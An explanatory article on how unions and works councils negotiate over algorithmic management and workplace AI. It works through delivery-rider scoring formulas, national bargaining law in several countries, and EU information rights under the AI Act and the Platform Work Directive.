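# Collective Bargaining over the Objectives of Deployed AI Systems

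## What it means to bargain over an AI system

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer, or a group of employers, and an organisation that represents workers, leading to a binding agreement. It usually covers pay, hours and safety. Unions and similar bodies now also negotiate over AI software that draws up shifts, ranks couriers, monitors staff, copies an actor's voice or takes over part of a job. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research group, notes that unions have long negotiated limits on invasive technology and requirements that employers give notice before introducing it.

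Much of the new bargaining concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) describes it as a shift from human discretion to data-driven systems. Staff can argue with a supervisor who assigns shifts unfairly, but when shifts are set by a formula, they have to challenge the formula, and the supervisor may not know what is in it.

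### Unions, works councils and disputes

Convention 154 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defines collective bargaining as all negotiations between employers and workers' organisations for "determining working conditions and terms of employment" or for regulating relations between the two sides. An AI system that decides who works on Saturday night affects working conditions, but whether the employer must negotiate about it depends on national law.

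A union's leverage, meaning what it can make the other side lose by withholding agreement, comes mainly from the strike. Once there is an agreement, the usual tool is the grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken it. Managers and union representatives first try to settle the complaint. If they fail, many agreements require arbitration, in which a neutral person accepted by both sides makes a binding decision. The arbitrator interprets the agreement, so an unwritten promise is hard to enforce.

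Several European countries have a second channel of worker representation, the works council, which a firm's staff elect and which may exist alongside unions. Under Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), staff can elect one in any establishment with at least five permanent employees. A council may not call a strike, but it has legal rights. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's note, sorts those that bear on AI into information, consultation and codetermination. Information means that the employer must tell the council about its plans in time. Consultation means that the employer must also discuss them while objections can still change them. Codetermination means that management needs the council's consent to make the decision. It applies, among other things, to technical devices for monitoring behaviour or performance, which include software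 according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a plain-language guide.

If the two sides cannot agree on a subject of codetermination, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only to break a tie. If the sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court picks one. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. The committee can write new terms, which gives it more power than a grievance arbitrator, who decides whether the employer broke existing ones.

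### What the employer controls

The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, usually the employer. The developer is the company that builds or trains the model. An investigation by Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), shows how the two divide control. Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy on software that its Spanish parent, GlovoApp23, develops and owns. Foodinho told inspectors that it could enter local parameters but could not modify the algorithm that assigns orders, and that it chose the components of the riders' score itself. A union bargaining with Foodinho could therefore have won different weights in the score directly, but Foodinho would have had to ask its parent for a different assignment algorithm.

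A parent company and its subsidiary at least belong to the same group, but an employer that licenses a system from an unrelated company may have much less say over it. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) warns that dependence on proprietary software can limit what even the employer can inspect, let alone the staff's representatives.

A second distinction is between a system's objective and its parameters. The objective is what its makers or users want it to maximise or achieve. A parameter is a setting that shapes the output, such as the weight of speed in a ranking. Glovo's *Algorithms*, a public page about the assignment software, gives the objective as offering orders to couriers "in the most efficient and fastest possible way". According to the page, couriers also earn the most for every order, which is not the same as earning the most per hour.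 Objectives and parameters are hard to separate in a weighted score, because a company that moves enough weight from speed to customer rating has in effect changed the system's objective.

Some of the numbers an AI system uses are learned from data rather than set by hand. Wolt's *Algorithmic Transparency*, a delivery company's account of its own software, describes a model that learns to predict travel times from past deliveries and updates its predictions hourly. Negotiators cannot sensibly write such a number into an agreement, so they would have to bargain over what data the model uses, how much error they will tolerate, and what happens to a rider when the prediction is wrong.

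### Five levels of clause

A clause in a collective agreement can govern an AI system at any of five levels: whether the employer uses it at all, what it optimises, its inputs and limits, who reviews its output, and who bears the consequences. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory of provisions from more than 175 US union agreements, groups them more broadly under rights and protections, the introduction and use of technology, and governance. The five levels are narrower because they sort clauses by the part of the system each one affects.

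Take a delivery app that ranks its riders and lets those with higher scores choose their shifts first. Each input runs from 0 to 1, and acceptance rate is the share of offered orders that a rider takes:

score = 0.6 × speed + 0.3 × acceptance rate + 0.1 × customer rating

| | Speed | Acceptance rate | Customer rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Rider B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

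Suppose rider A is faster than rider B but turns down half the orders, so the score lets B choose first. Foodinho used scores of this form. In 2019 its formula gave 35% to work in high-demand hours, 35% to "platform productivity", 15% to customer feedback, 10% to orders delivered and 5% to feedback from restaurants and shops. Productivity depended partly on accepting an order within 30 seconds, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the case by the law firm Portolano Cavallo. By early 2023 the company had a new formula with different weights in each city. For Florence, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) lists 45% for deliveries, 33% for customer rating, 17% for high-demand shifts and 5% for no-shows.

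A clause on *use* could bar the app from ranking riders. Shifts would then go by rota, by lottery or to whoever books first, and neither score would matter. Compliance is fairly easy to check. But riders who did well out of the ranking would lose that advantage, and B might vote against the clause.

A clause on the *objective* changes the software's purpose without replacing the software. The union might ask that the app fill every shift and spread the busy hours evenly among the riders who want them. Whichever of A and B had worked fewer busy hours lately would then choose first, even if the other was faster. Compliance would be hard to prove without a measure of "evenly", perhaps the largest gap in busy hours that the parties will allow over a month, because the company could keep the old formula and call the result even.

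The arithmetic matters most for *inputs and limits*. Suppose the parties remove acceptance rate from the formula and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. Speed now counts for 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and customer rating for about 0.14. A scores 0.90 and B about 0.73, so their order reverses. Cutting acceptance's weight from 0.30 to 0.25, with the same rescaling, is enough to put A ahead by 0.800 to 0.796; at 0.26, B still leads. A limit can help B instead. If the union, worried about road safety, wins a rule that speed above 0.8 earns no extra credit, A falls to 0.72 under the original weights and B stays at 0.81.

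The weights are also only part of the formula. On a help page for couriers, Glovo describes an acceptance measure equal to accepted orders minus rejected ones, divided by the number of offers. By that definition, A's acceptance rate is 0 instead of 0.5, and A's score drops to 0.63 with the weights unchanged. Garante Privacy records that Foodinho also rescaled each input across all couriers in a city, so if the lowest value was 4 and the highest 5, the 4 became a 0. An agreement that fixes only the weights leaves the company free to change how inputs are defined and scaled.

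An input left out of a formula can also still affect the score through another input. Acceptance was not among the four components of the 2023 formula, but deliveries made up 45% of it in Florence, and a rider who refuses many orders will usually deliver fewer. An input can also disadvantage a group without mentioning it. In November 2023, on a petition from three unions, a Palermo court ruled that Foodinho's points system discriminated against disabled riders, older riders and those with particular family circumstances. ANSA's *Foodinho's point system for riders ruled discriminatory* (2023) reports that the system rewarded riders for making more deliveries and for being available at peak times.

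A clause on *review* leaves the formula unchanged and gives someone the power to correct its results. Suppose A received ten offers and refused five, two of them because a flood had closed the road. A reviewer who strikes out those two offers raises A's acceptance rate to five in eight and A's score to just under 0.82, ahead of B. Much depends on who the reviewer is. Foodinho had a process it called "Grievance" for riders whose accounts it meant to close. It emailed the rider, who had six days to reply while the account stayed suspended, and its own operations team judged the reply. Under a collective agreement, such a dispute could go on to a neutral arbitrator. Arbitration would take a lot of time, though, since Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022.

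The last level is *consequences*. A clause at this level leaves B ahead of A by 0.81 to 0.78 but limits the effect of that difference. If both want the same six busy hours and there is room for only one rider, B gets all six. A clause that keeps two of those hours out of the ranked booking gives A a chance at them. Foodinho voluntarily did something similar in 2019. It left some places in every slot for a second round of booking, open to all riders whatever their score, so as not to penalise new recruits too heavily. Other clauses at this level might forbid the company to cut pay or dismiss anyone because of a score, or require it to compensate riders for hours they lost through an error.

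### Three routes and six tests

Bargaining is one of three ways workers can gain some oversight of an AI system. Another is individual rights, which let a worker ask for an explanation or a review of a decision about herself. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives platform workers such rights in countries that ratify it. The third is regulation, in which public authorities set and enforce rules for employers. The latest example is the Italian decree on platform work that took effect on 2 December 2026, which Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) describes. In bargaining, workers' representatives negotiate terms for a particular workplace or industry and, as Marciniak puts it, can convert abstract rights into enforceable rules.

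*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) makes a much bigger claim for bargaining. It argues that the people use unions to govern the systems that control their work, and that agencies should not override the outcome with their own guidelines. This seems too strong, because a riders' union answers to riders, while the same software also affects customers, restaurants and job applicants, who have no vote in the union.

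The routes can be compared on six tests. One is access to information, which for the riders means the weights, the definitions and the scaling. An information right is a legal or contractual right of representatives to learn how a system works or what the employer uses it for, and such rights vary in depth. The new ILO convention obliges platforms to disclose that they use automated systems and how far these affect working conditions, but it does not require them to disclose any weights. Expertise is a separate test, because someone must notice that 0.25 changes the ranking and 0.26 does not. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* treats outside advice as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI.

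Bargaining also involves the power to change the system. Even if A received a full explanation of why B chose first, B would still choose first the following week. Speed matters too. Foodinho opened its booking calendar twice a week, so a faulty score could reduce a rider's working hours within days, but Garante Privacy issued its order in June 2021, almost two years after inspecting the company in July 2019.

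Coverage determines who gets the protection. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a legal commentary, notes that people under comparable automated control may have different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform or for a conventional firm. Collective agreements also limit coverage to a particular workplace, occupation or industry.

Durability, finally, is whether a protection outlasts the next software update, a change of supplier or the end of the contract. Foodinho replaced its formula between inspections, so a clause that named the 2019 weights would have applied to nothing by 2023. One remedy is a reopener clause, which lets either side restart negotiation on a subject before the agreement expires. Another is the rule in German law that when a works agreement on a subject of codetermination expires, its terms stay in force until the parties make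 a new one.

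## Securing the right to negotiate

Even when its staff have a union, an employer has to negotiate over an AI system only in some cases. In the United States the duty depends on what the system does to working conditions and on which rights the union has already signed away. In Germany it depends on whether the software can monitor people. Britain's compulsory bargaining procedure covers an AI system only where it affects pay, hours or holidays, and self-employed drivers may break competition law by bargaining collectively.

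### What American employers must discuss

The National Labor Relations Act governs most private-sector bargaining in the United States, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces it. The act requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from permissive ones, which either side may raise and the other may decline to discuss. According to Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*, a party breaks the law by refusing to bargain over a mandatory subject or by insisting on a permissive one until talks reach an impasse. The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees union representative* lists a union's internal affairs as a permissive subject. A demand that a bank's chatbot give customers better advice would probably be permissive too,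 since it concerns customers more than staff.

Even on a mandatory subject, the employer must negotiate but does not have to agree. If talks reach a genuine impasse, it can usually put its last offer into effect, and the union's remaining leverage is the strike.

Monitoring is a fairly clear case, because the NLRB has long treated workplace surveillance cameras as a mandatory subject of bargaining. Replacing staff is a harder case, and two Supreme Court decisions on related questions reached different results. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer contracted out its maintenance work to save money. The Court held that it should have bargained first, since the same work continued with different workers. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a company closed part of its business, and the Court held that it did not have to bargain over that decision.

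An insurer that replaces claims handlers with a model doing the same work more cheaply resembles the employer in *Fibreboard*, which had to bargain. If the insurer launches a new kind of policy that needs no claims handlers, it has a better case for refusing to bargain under *First National Maintenance*. Many companies will have both motives, and a union can do little to prove which one mattered. The NLRB has not yet settled the question for layoffs caused by AI. In a related complaint in 2025, SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, accused Llama Productions, the company that signed its contract for the game Fortnite, of replacing performers with an AI-generated Darth Vader voice without notice or bargaining. Some unions have withdrawn cases of this kind because they feared that the current Board would rule against them and set a precedent that binds other unions.

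The NLRB's *Employer union rights and obligations* lists subcontracting, relocation and other operational changes as decisions that may be exempt from the duty to bargain, but the employer must still bargain over their effects on employees. This bargaining typically covers severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs. By the time it begins, the employer has usually bought the system, and the union can no longer offer to accept a different one.

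### How a union can sign the right away

Most American union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer may make alone. Much can depend on its wording, as a dispute over truck cameras shows. Endurance Environmental Solutions, a waste haulier, had a contract with a Teamsters local that let it "implement changes in equipment". In 2020 it decided to put cameras in all 400 of its trucks, including the five or six that the local's members drove in Florence, Kentucky. According to the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), one camera faced the road and the other faced the driver. They recorded continuously but permanently saved only the ten seconds before and the five seconds after an event such as hard braking. An outside reviewer then scored the clip, and the company decided whether to coach or discipline the driver.

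The company told its drivers about the cameras before offering to bargain. When the union objected, the safety manager replied that the company had seen no need for collective bargaining. In a later letter, the line "bargaining at the expense of safety cannot be a starting point" was struck through but still legible.

Under the "contract coverage" test, which the Board had adopted in 2019, the company had no further duty to bargain if the cameras came within the scope of the clause, even if the clause never mentioned them. A judge found that they did, because trucks were equipment and adding cameras to them was a change in equipment. In December 2024 the Board rejected that test and went back to an older one, under which a union gives up its right to bargain only if the waiver is "clear and unmistakable". Under the older test, a general right to change equipment did not cover surveillance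 of drivers.

The ruling came almost four years after the union's first demand. The two sides began negotiating a new contract in September 2021 and took less than two months to reach a tentative agreement on how the company could use the cameras.

The stricter test may not last. In August 2026 the Board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, called for a return to contract coverage. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, still told regional offices to keep applying existing law. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the Board now has a 3–1 Republican majority and that its precedents stand until it changes them. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the majority first reversed a precedent in September, on an unrelated question of discipline.

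Carey also wants to challenge two 2023 decisions that limit the changes an employer can make without bargaining, even when it has long made similar ones. Overturning them could matter a great deal for software, because an employer that has updated its scheduling system every spring might argue that adding a new model in this year's update just continues the practice.

The present rule is also weaker than it looks, because federal appeals courts can overturn the Board. Littler, another law firm, lists four appeals courts that apply the contract coverage test. One is the D.C. Circuit, where any employer that loses before the Board can appeal, wherever the workplace is. To be safe under either test, a union therefore has to address AI in the management-rights clause itself, for instance by adding that a right to change equipment does not include monitoring or automated decisions.

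### Consent in Germany, consultation in France, recognition in Britain

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the German *Works Constitution Act* gives works councils a right of consent over devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so an employer needs consent even if it promises never to look at the log files. The Endurance cameras would clearly have needed consent.

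The right to negotiate may not cover software that the employer cannot use to monitor employees. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, and the employer had no access to the data those accounts produced. The same reasoning would not apply to a company-run chatbot that stored each employee's questions.

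If the council refuses consent, the employer has to persuade it or go to the conciliation committee at its own expense. The committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of the staff, and either side then has two weeks to ask a labour court to find that the committee exceeded its discretion. An employer that switches the system on in the meantime risks an injunction. The council therefore cannot block a monitoring system permanently, but it can usually delay it until someone has written rules for its use.

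The right is much weaker where jobs are at stake. In companies with more than 20 employees, management must consult the council about fundamentally new working methods and try to reach a compromise, but the council cannot veto the change. It can generally use the conciliation committee to force a social plan that compensates the people who lose by the change. Germany thus also separates the decision from its effects, but it draws the line in a different place, giving the council much more power over the decision to monitor staff than over the decision to replace them.

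In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its social and economic committee, the elected staff body, before it introduces new technology. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer pays 80% of the expert's fee. If the committee gives no opinion in that time, this counts as a negative opinion. The employer can go ahead without the committee's consent, but the duty to consult still has some force because judges can suspend a tool that an employer introduces before the consultation is over.

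Employers in Britain start with more freedom than in either country. *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* (Collins and Atkinson, 2023) describes a default under which workers have no say over the systems their employer adopts. Courts even read a duty to cooperate with new technology into employment contracts. To negotiate, a union needs the employer to recognise it as a bargaining partner. Employers can grant recognition voluntarily and on any subject. Staff at the AI developer Google DeepMind have sought recognition.

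If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body. Under the law as it stood in 2023, at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit had to be union members, and a majority of the unit had to be likely to support recognition. If a ballot followed, the union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit. In a unit of 1,000 workers, a vote of 390 to 100 in favour would have failed. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for removing the 40% rule and lets ministers lower the membership threshold.

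Collins and Atkinson point out that compulsory recognition gives a union the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A union could therefore negotiate over an algorithm that sets the price of each task or allocates shifts. The right mostly excludes software used in recruitment, discipline or performance ratings, though workers may lawfully strike to have it included. The position in Germany is almost the opposite, since performance monitoring gives a works council its strongest claim to negotiate.

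### Drivers and couriers who are self-employed

Many delivery riders would have trouble using several of these rights because their platforms class them as self-employed. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo riders could not use the compulsory recognition procedure. Their contracts let them send almost anyone else to do a delivery, which the court considered incompatible with an employment relationship. The NLRA also excludes independent contractors.

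Competition law is a second obstacle. It treats a self-employed person as a business, so 500 drivers who agree on a minimum fare can look like 500 firms fixing a price. Employees are exempt. The case for exempting drivers too is that a driver who cannot set her fares, see how the app assigns trips or take her customers elsewhere has little in common with an independent firm. The objection is that genuine small businesses could use the same argument to form a cartel at their customers' expense.

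Authorities have accepted some collective action by self-employed workers. In 2022, European Commission guidelines said that EU competition law does not stop self-employed people who work alone, expressly including those who work through digital platforms, from bargaining collectively if their situation is comparable to that of employees. The same year, a US appeals court in Boston held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race over pay without breaching antitrust law, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. Courts elsewhere in the US are not bound by that ruling, and few driver groups can afford the litigation needed to test whether they would follow it.

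An American state can remove most of this risk by both authorizing and supervising the negotiations. The Supreme Court exempts private parties from federal antitrust law when they follow a clear state policy under active state supervision. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2015 to let drivers bargain collectively, but in 2018 a federal appeals court refused to apply the exemption, partly because the city, not the state, was supervising. This explains why the two later state laws bring in a public authority at the end of negotiations.

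Massachusetts voters approved Question 3 in November 2024. It lets ride-hailing drivers, who remain contractors, bargain with companies such as Uber and Lyft over pay, benefits and working conditions. An organisation needs signatures from 5% of active drivers to begin the process and 25% to represent all the drivers in the state. California's AB 1340, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, sets these thresholds at 10% and 30% and applies to more than 800,000 drivers. Uber and Lyft accepted it as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they must carry.

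AB 1340 took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither law directly sets a fare or changes an algorithm. Drivers get new terms only after an organisation has collected signatures, negotiated with the companies and won state approval, and if talks fail, arbitration can add another stage. The low signature thresholds make sense for a workforce with high turnover and no shared workplace, but they also mean that an organisation with signatures from a quarter or a third of active drivers may represent all of them. Neither law covers food couriers.

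### Employers' refusals in Canada

A legal right to bargain does not guarantee a clause on AI. Crystal Braunwarth of the BC Federation of Labour, whose member unions represent 500,000 workers in British Columbia, said that employers there were "just flat out refusing" to negotiate over AI. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports such refusals in talks for longshore workers, health-care workers and teachers. The teachers' union had asked only for a committee to discuss AI, and its representative said the employer would not even discuss the request.

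The British Columbia Institute of Technology gave its reasons more fully. Its faculty and staff association, which has 1,800 members, began bargaining in October 2025. It proposed adding AI to the contract's language on technological change and setting up a joint committee. It also wanted the institute to disclose any AI surveillance and have a person review every hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, the institute's vice-president for people, replied that AI was changing too quickly for the two sides to agree on wording, and that the institute already had an AI council drawn from its leadership. The association was unconvinced, but AI was not among its priorities, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May 2026.

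The argument about speed has some merit against a clause that fixes the weights in a formula, since Foodinho changed its formula between two inspections, but it is much less persuasive against what the association had asked for. A committee can discuss next year's system as easily as this year's, and a rule that a person must review a dismissal applies whichever model recommended it. A reopener clause would have dealt with most of the remaining concern. Braunwarth's own union, a film and theatre local with about 10,000 members, has a contract that defines generative AI and requires consultation before an employer deploys a tool. Some of its wording dates from 2023, and she told Phan Nay that it still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp".

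Hospital workers in Ontario may not strike, so when talks fail, an arbitration board writes the terms of their new contract. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked such a board to make hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The board refused on 17 August 2026, in an award for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the board found that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to include changes related to AI.

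OPSEU lost, but it can now quote the board's reading of the article if a hospital brings in AI and claims that the article does not apply. It did not get the duty it had asked for, which would have applied as soon as a hospital anticipated using AI. Arbitrators in these cases generally try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to by themselves, and they tend to want proof that the old wording has failed, which a union seeking protection against a new technology will seldom have in time.

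### Who has a union, and how to reach the rest

Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* puts the number with union representation in 2025 at about 16.5 million, the highest in 16 years but only 11.2% of workers. The rate was about 36% in education, training and library jobs, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. The low rates in computing and finance are a problem for anyone who relies on bargaining to govern AI, since programming and financial analysis are among the work that current models do best. Public employees raise the overall rate. In the private sector, 6% of workers were union members in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal research group.

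Collective agreements can cover most workers even where few belong to a union. In France, fewer than one in ten private-sector employees belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all private-sector employees, because unions and employers' associations negotiate for whole industries and the government extends their agreements to firms that took no part. German works councils do not depend on union membership either. Employees have elected councils in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, but the workplaces with councils tend to be large and employ roughly two-fifths of the workforce.

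The French example illustrates the main attraction of sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers an entire industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published in October 2026, argues that even high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers as technology changes. Competition is one reason to think so. A delivery firm that agrees to stop ranking its riders by speed may lose business to a rival that still does, so it will resist the clause. The firm has much less reason to object if the same rule binds its rival.

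An industry-wide agreement covers more firms than a local one, but in less detail. Collins and Atkinson value collective bargaining partly because the parties can fit an agreement to a particular firm, which legislation cannot do. Foodinho used different weights in each Italian city, and a national negotiator would have struggled to say what they should be in Florence. Small firms may also have to follow procedures that large ones designed for themselves, and workers who get the benefits without joining the union have less reason to pay dues. These seem to be good reasons to keep weights and thresholds out of a sectoral agreement. They are weaker reasons to oppose industry-wide rules on notice, human review or the use of biometric data, which local negotiators would be free to add to.

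Some American reformers prioritise changes other than sectoral bargaining. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* called on Congress to pass bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, that bill would ban compulsory anti-union meetings, introduce civil penalties for breaking labour law and change how the law classifies contractors. It would not introduce sectoral bargaining. Business groups object most strongly to the contractor provision, which they say would leave freelancers with less work and flexibility.

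A smaller reform might do more about AI specifically. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. If the law named the introduction of AI as a mandatory subject of bargaining, unions would no longer have to prove that an employer's motive was labour costs rather than a new line of business. This change would not help the roughly 89% of workers without union representation. The same proposal also mentions tripartite boards, on which government, employers and workers together set standards for an industry. These boards could cover workplaces where no union has members.

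All of this assumes that federal labor law keeps working. New York and California passed laws in 2025 to let state agencies oversee private-sector bargaining if the NLRA is no longer in force or the NLRB stops enforcing it, and the Center for American Progress urges other states to copy them. Federal judges blocked both laws within months, ruling that Congress had left this oversight to the NLRB.

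## Finding out what the system optimises

Negotiators with the right to bargain over an AI system still need to know what it does before they can propose changes. In some countries, the law requires employers to explain their software to staff representatives. Where it doesn't, or where the explanation lacks detail, workers can record what the software does and infer what it optimises. Both methods leave gaps, so a union will usually want to use both.

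### What representatives need to see

With a points formula such as Foodinho's, representatives who know the weights, definitions and scaling can recalculate a rider's score in a spreadsheet and see what a proposed change would do.

Representatives should ask for a machine-learning model's training target and for the rule that turns its output into a decision, because the model has no formula that a person can usefully read. The training target is the quantity the model learns to predict or increase, such as the minutes until delivery. The developer picks this target, and software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly millions of them, until the model does well on past data. The decision rule matters because a prediction that a rider will be late affects nobody until a manager decides that the app will send fewer orders to riders with a high predicted delay.

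Some newer systems are built around a language model, and in these the employer's written instructions matter most. A supermarket that uses a language model to draft its rotas might tell it to keep wages below 12% of sales and to respect staff preferences where possible. Those two instructions make up most of the objective, and the words "where possible" show that staff preferences give way when the two conflict.

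All of this describes what the employer wants from the system, which may differ from what the system does. Test results help show what it does, for example by comparing how often the model overestimates the speed of cyclists and of scooter riders. Logs are better because they record the inputs and outcome of each real decision. Representatives also need a dated history of changes, or they may pool logs from before and after an update and study two systems as if they were one.

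### Same parameters, different objectives

Employers who disclose anything about a model tend to disclose its main inputs and their approximate weights. Even when accurate, this information can leave the objective unclear.

Two systems can have the same published list of inputs and weights but optimise different things. Suppose two delivery apps each report that they consider a rider's distance from the restaurant (50%), her record of accepting orders (30%) and the hour of the day (20%). The first app's model learned to predict which rider will deliver soonest, and the second's learned to predict the lowest fee each rider will accept. A rider who hardly ever refuses gets more orders from the first app, because accepting quickly saves time. The second app pays her €3.20 for a job that would have earned a choosier colleague €4, because its model predicts from her record that she will accept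 the lower fee.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Analysts can calculate how much an input matters to a model in several ways, and the results can differ. If speed and deliveries per hour rise and fall together, one method may attribute nearly all the effect to speed while another splits it evenly between the two. The figures are also usually averages, so an input that counts for 5% across all riders may decide the result for a rider with an unusual record.

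Asking for a test is often more useful. The employer takes a real rider's data, changes only her acceptance rate, say from 50% to 100%, and reports what happens to her offers and fees. Representatives can learn a lot from a few hundred such tests without seeing any code.

### Spain's Riders Law and the EU's AI Act

Spain's Riders Law of 2021 came out of an agreement between the government, the two largest unions and the main employers' associations. Its best-known provision presumes that delivery riders are employees. Another gives works councils in every industry the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems that affect working conditions, hiring or continued employment.

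The word "instructions" seems broad enough to include what an employer writes to a language model, even if the legislators had simpler software in mind. But the law does not mention objectives or test results, and it does not specify how detailed the answer has to be, so a company could provide a page of general description and claim that it had complied.

The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers, but requires less of them. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that it will use the system on them. High-risk systems include many of those that select applicants, evaluate staff, allocate tasks according to behaviour or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. The notice need not explain how the system works, but a union that receives it learns about the system and can ask questions.

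The act also requires documents that are worth asking for. Developers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose and accuracy, and deployers must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The act does not entitle representatives to see either, so they would have to rely on national law or negotiate for access. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

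### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed information rights apply only to work organised through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) requires platforms to tell workers' representatives in writing which automated systems they use, what data those systems take in, and what the main parameters are, with their relative importance. Platforms must do this before they start using a system, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever the representatives ask.

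The directive requires platforms to disclose the aim of systems that monitor people, but does not expressly require this for systems that assign work or set pay. It partly makes up for this by requiring platforms to explain how a worker's data or behaviour influences the decisions. The second delivery app in the example should therefore have to disclose that accepting more orders can lower a rider's fees. Its lawyers would probably prefer to say that the app matches fees to market conditions, so representatives would have to insist on a more specific explanation.

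The preamble to the European Union's directive makes clear that a platform has these duties even when an outside company runs its software. Under the directive, Foodinho, which used its parent's algorithm, would have had to obtain the information and pass it on.

Platforms must consult representatives about decisions likely to introduce such a system or substantially change its use. If the representatives need an expert, they may choose one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays the expert's reasonable costs. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect people, involving the representatives and sending them the results.

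The right to an expert applies only to the consultation procedure. An expert whom the platform pays to assess a planned change is not guaranteed payment for studying the two-yearly evaluation or last month's suspensions. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, urges governments to extend the right to all the directive's rules on algorithmic management, and to extend those rules to all workers. The second proposal would affect far more people. Software like that used for couriers may also set a warehouse worker's shifts, but the directive covers her only if her employer is a platform.

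Human review can also give unions information. Only a person may decide to suspend a worker or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. Representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf where national law allows it, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Each reply concerns one person, but a union with fifty replies can compare the reasons. If thirty riders lost shifts for "low reliability" and most of them had been ill, the union has learned that the system may penalise illness, which a list of parameters would not have shown. Deliveroo's old system in Italy worked much like this. Simet and Bacciarelli recall that a Bologna court found it unlawful in 2020 because it reduced riders' access to shifts after missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike.

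Self-employed riders get only some of these rights. They can receive the information about automated systems. Their representatives can receive it too where national law recognises them, but only to protect personal data. Only employees have the rights to consultation and a paid expert. To limit how many people miss out on these, the directive presumes employment wherever the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

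### Four countries by the deadline

EU directives take effect through national laws, so much depends on how each government words those laws. In *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023) judged the Commission's original draft good overall but expected fierce lobbying against it, including after adoption.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other countries had finished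 consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, did not yet count Lithuania among the countries that had complied. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

Germany delayed despite warnings. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

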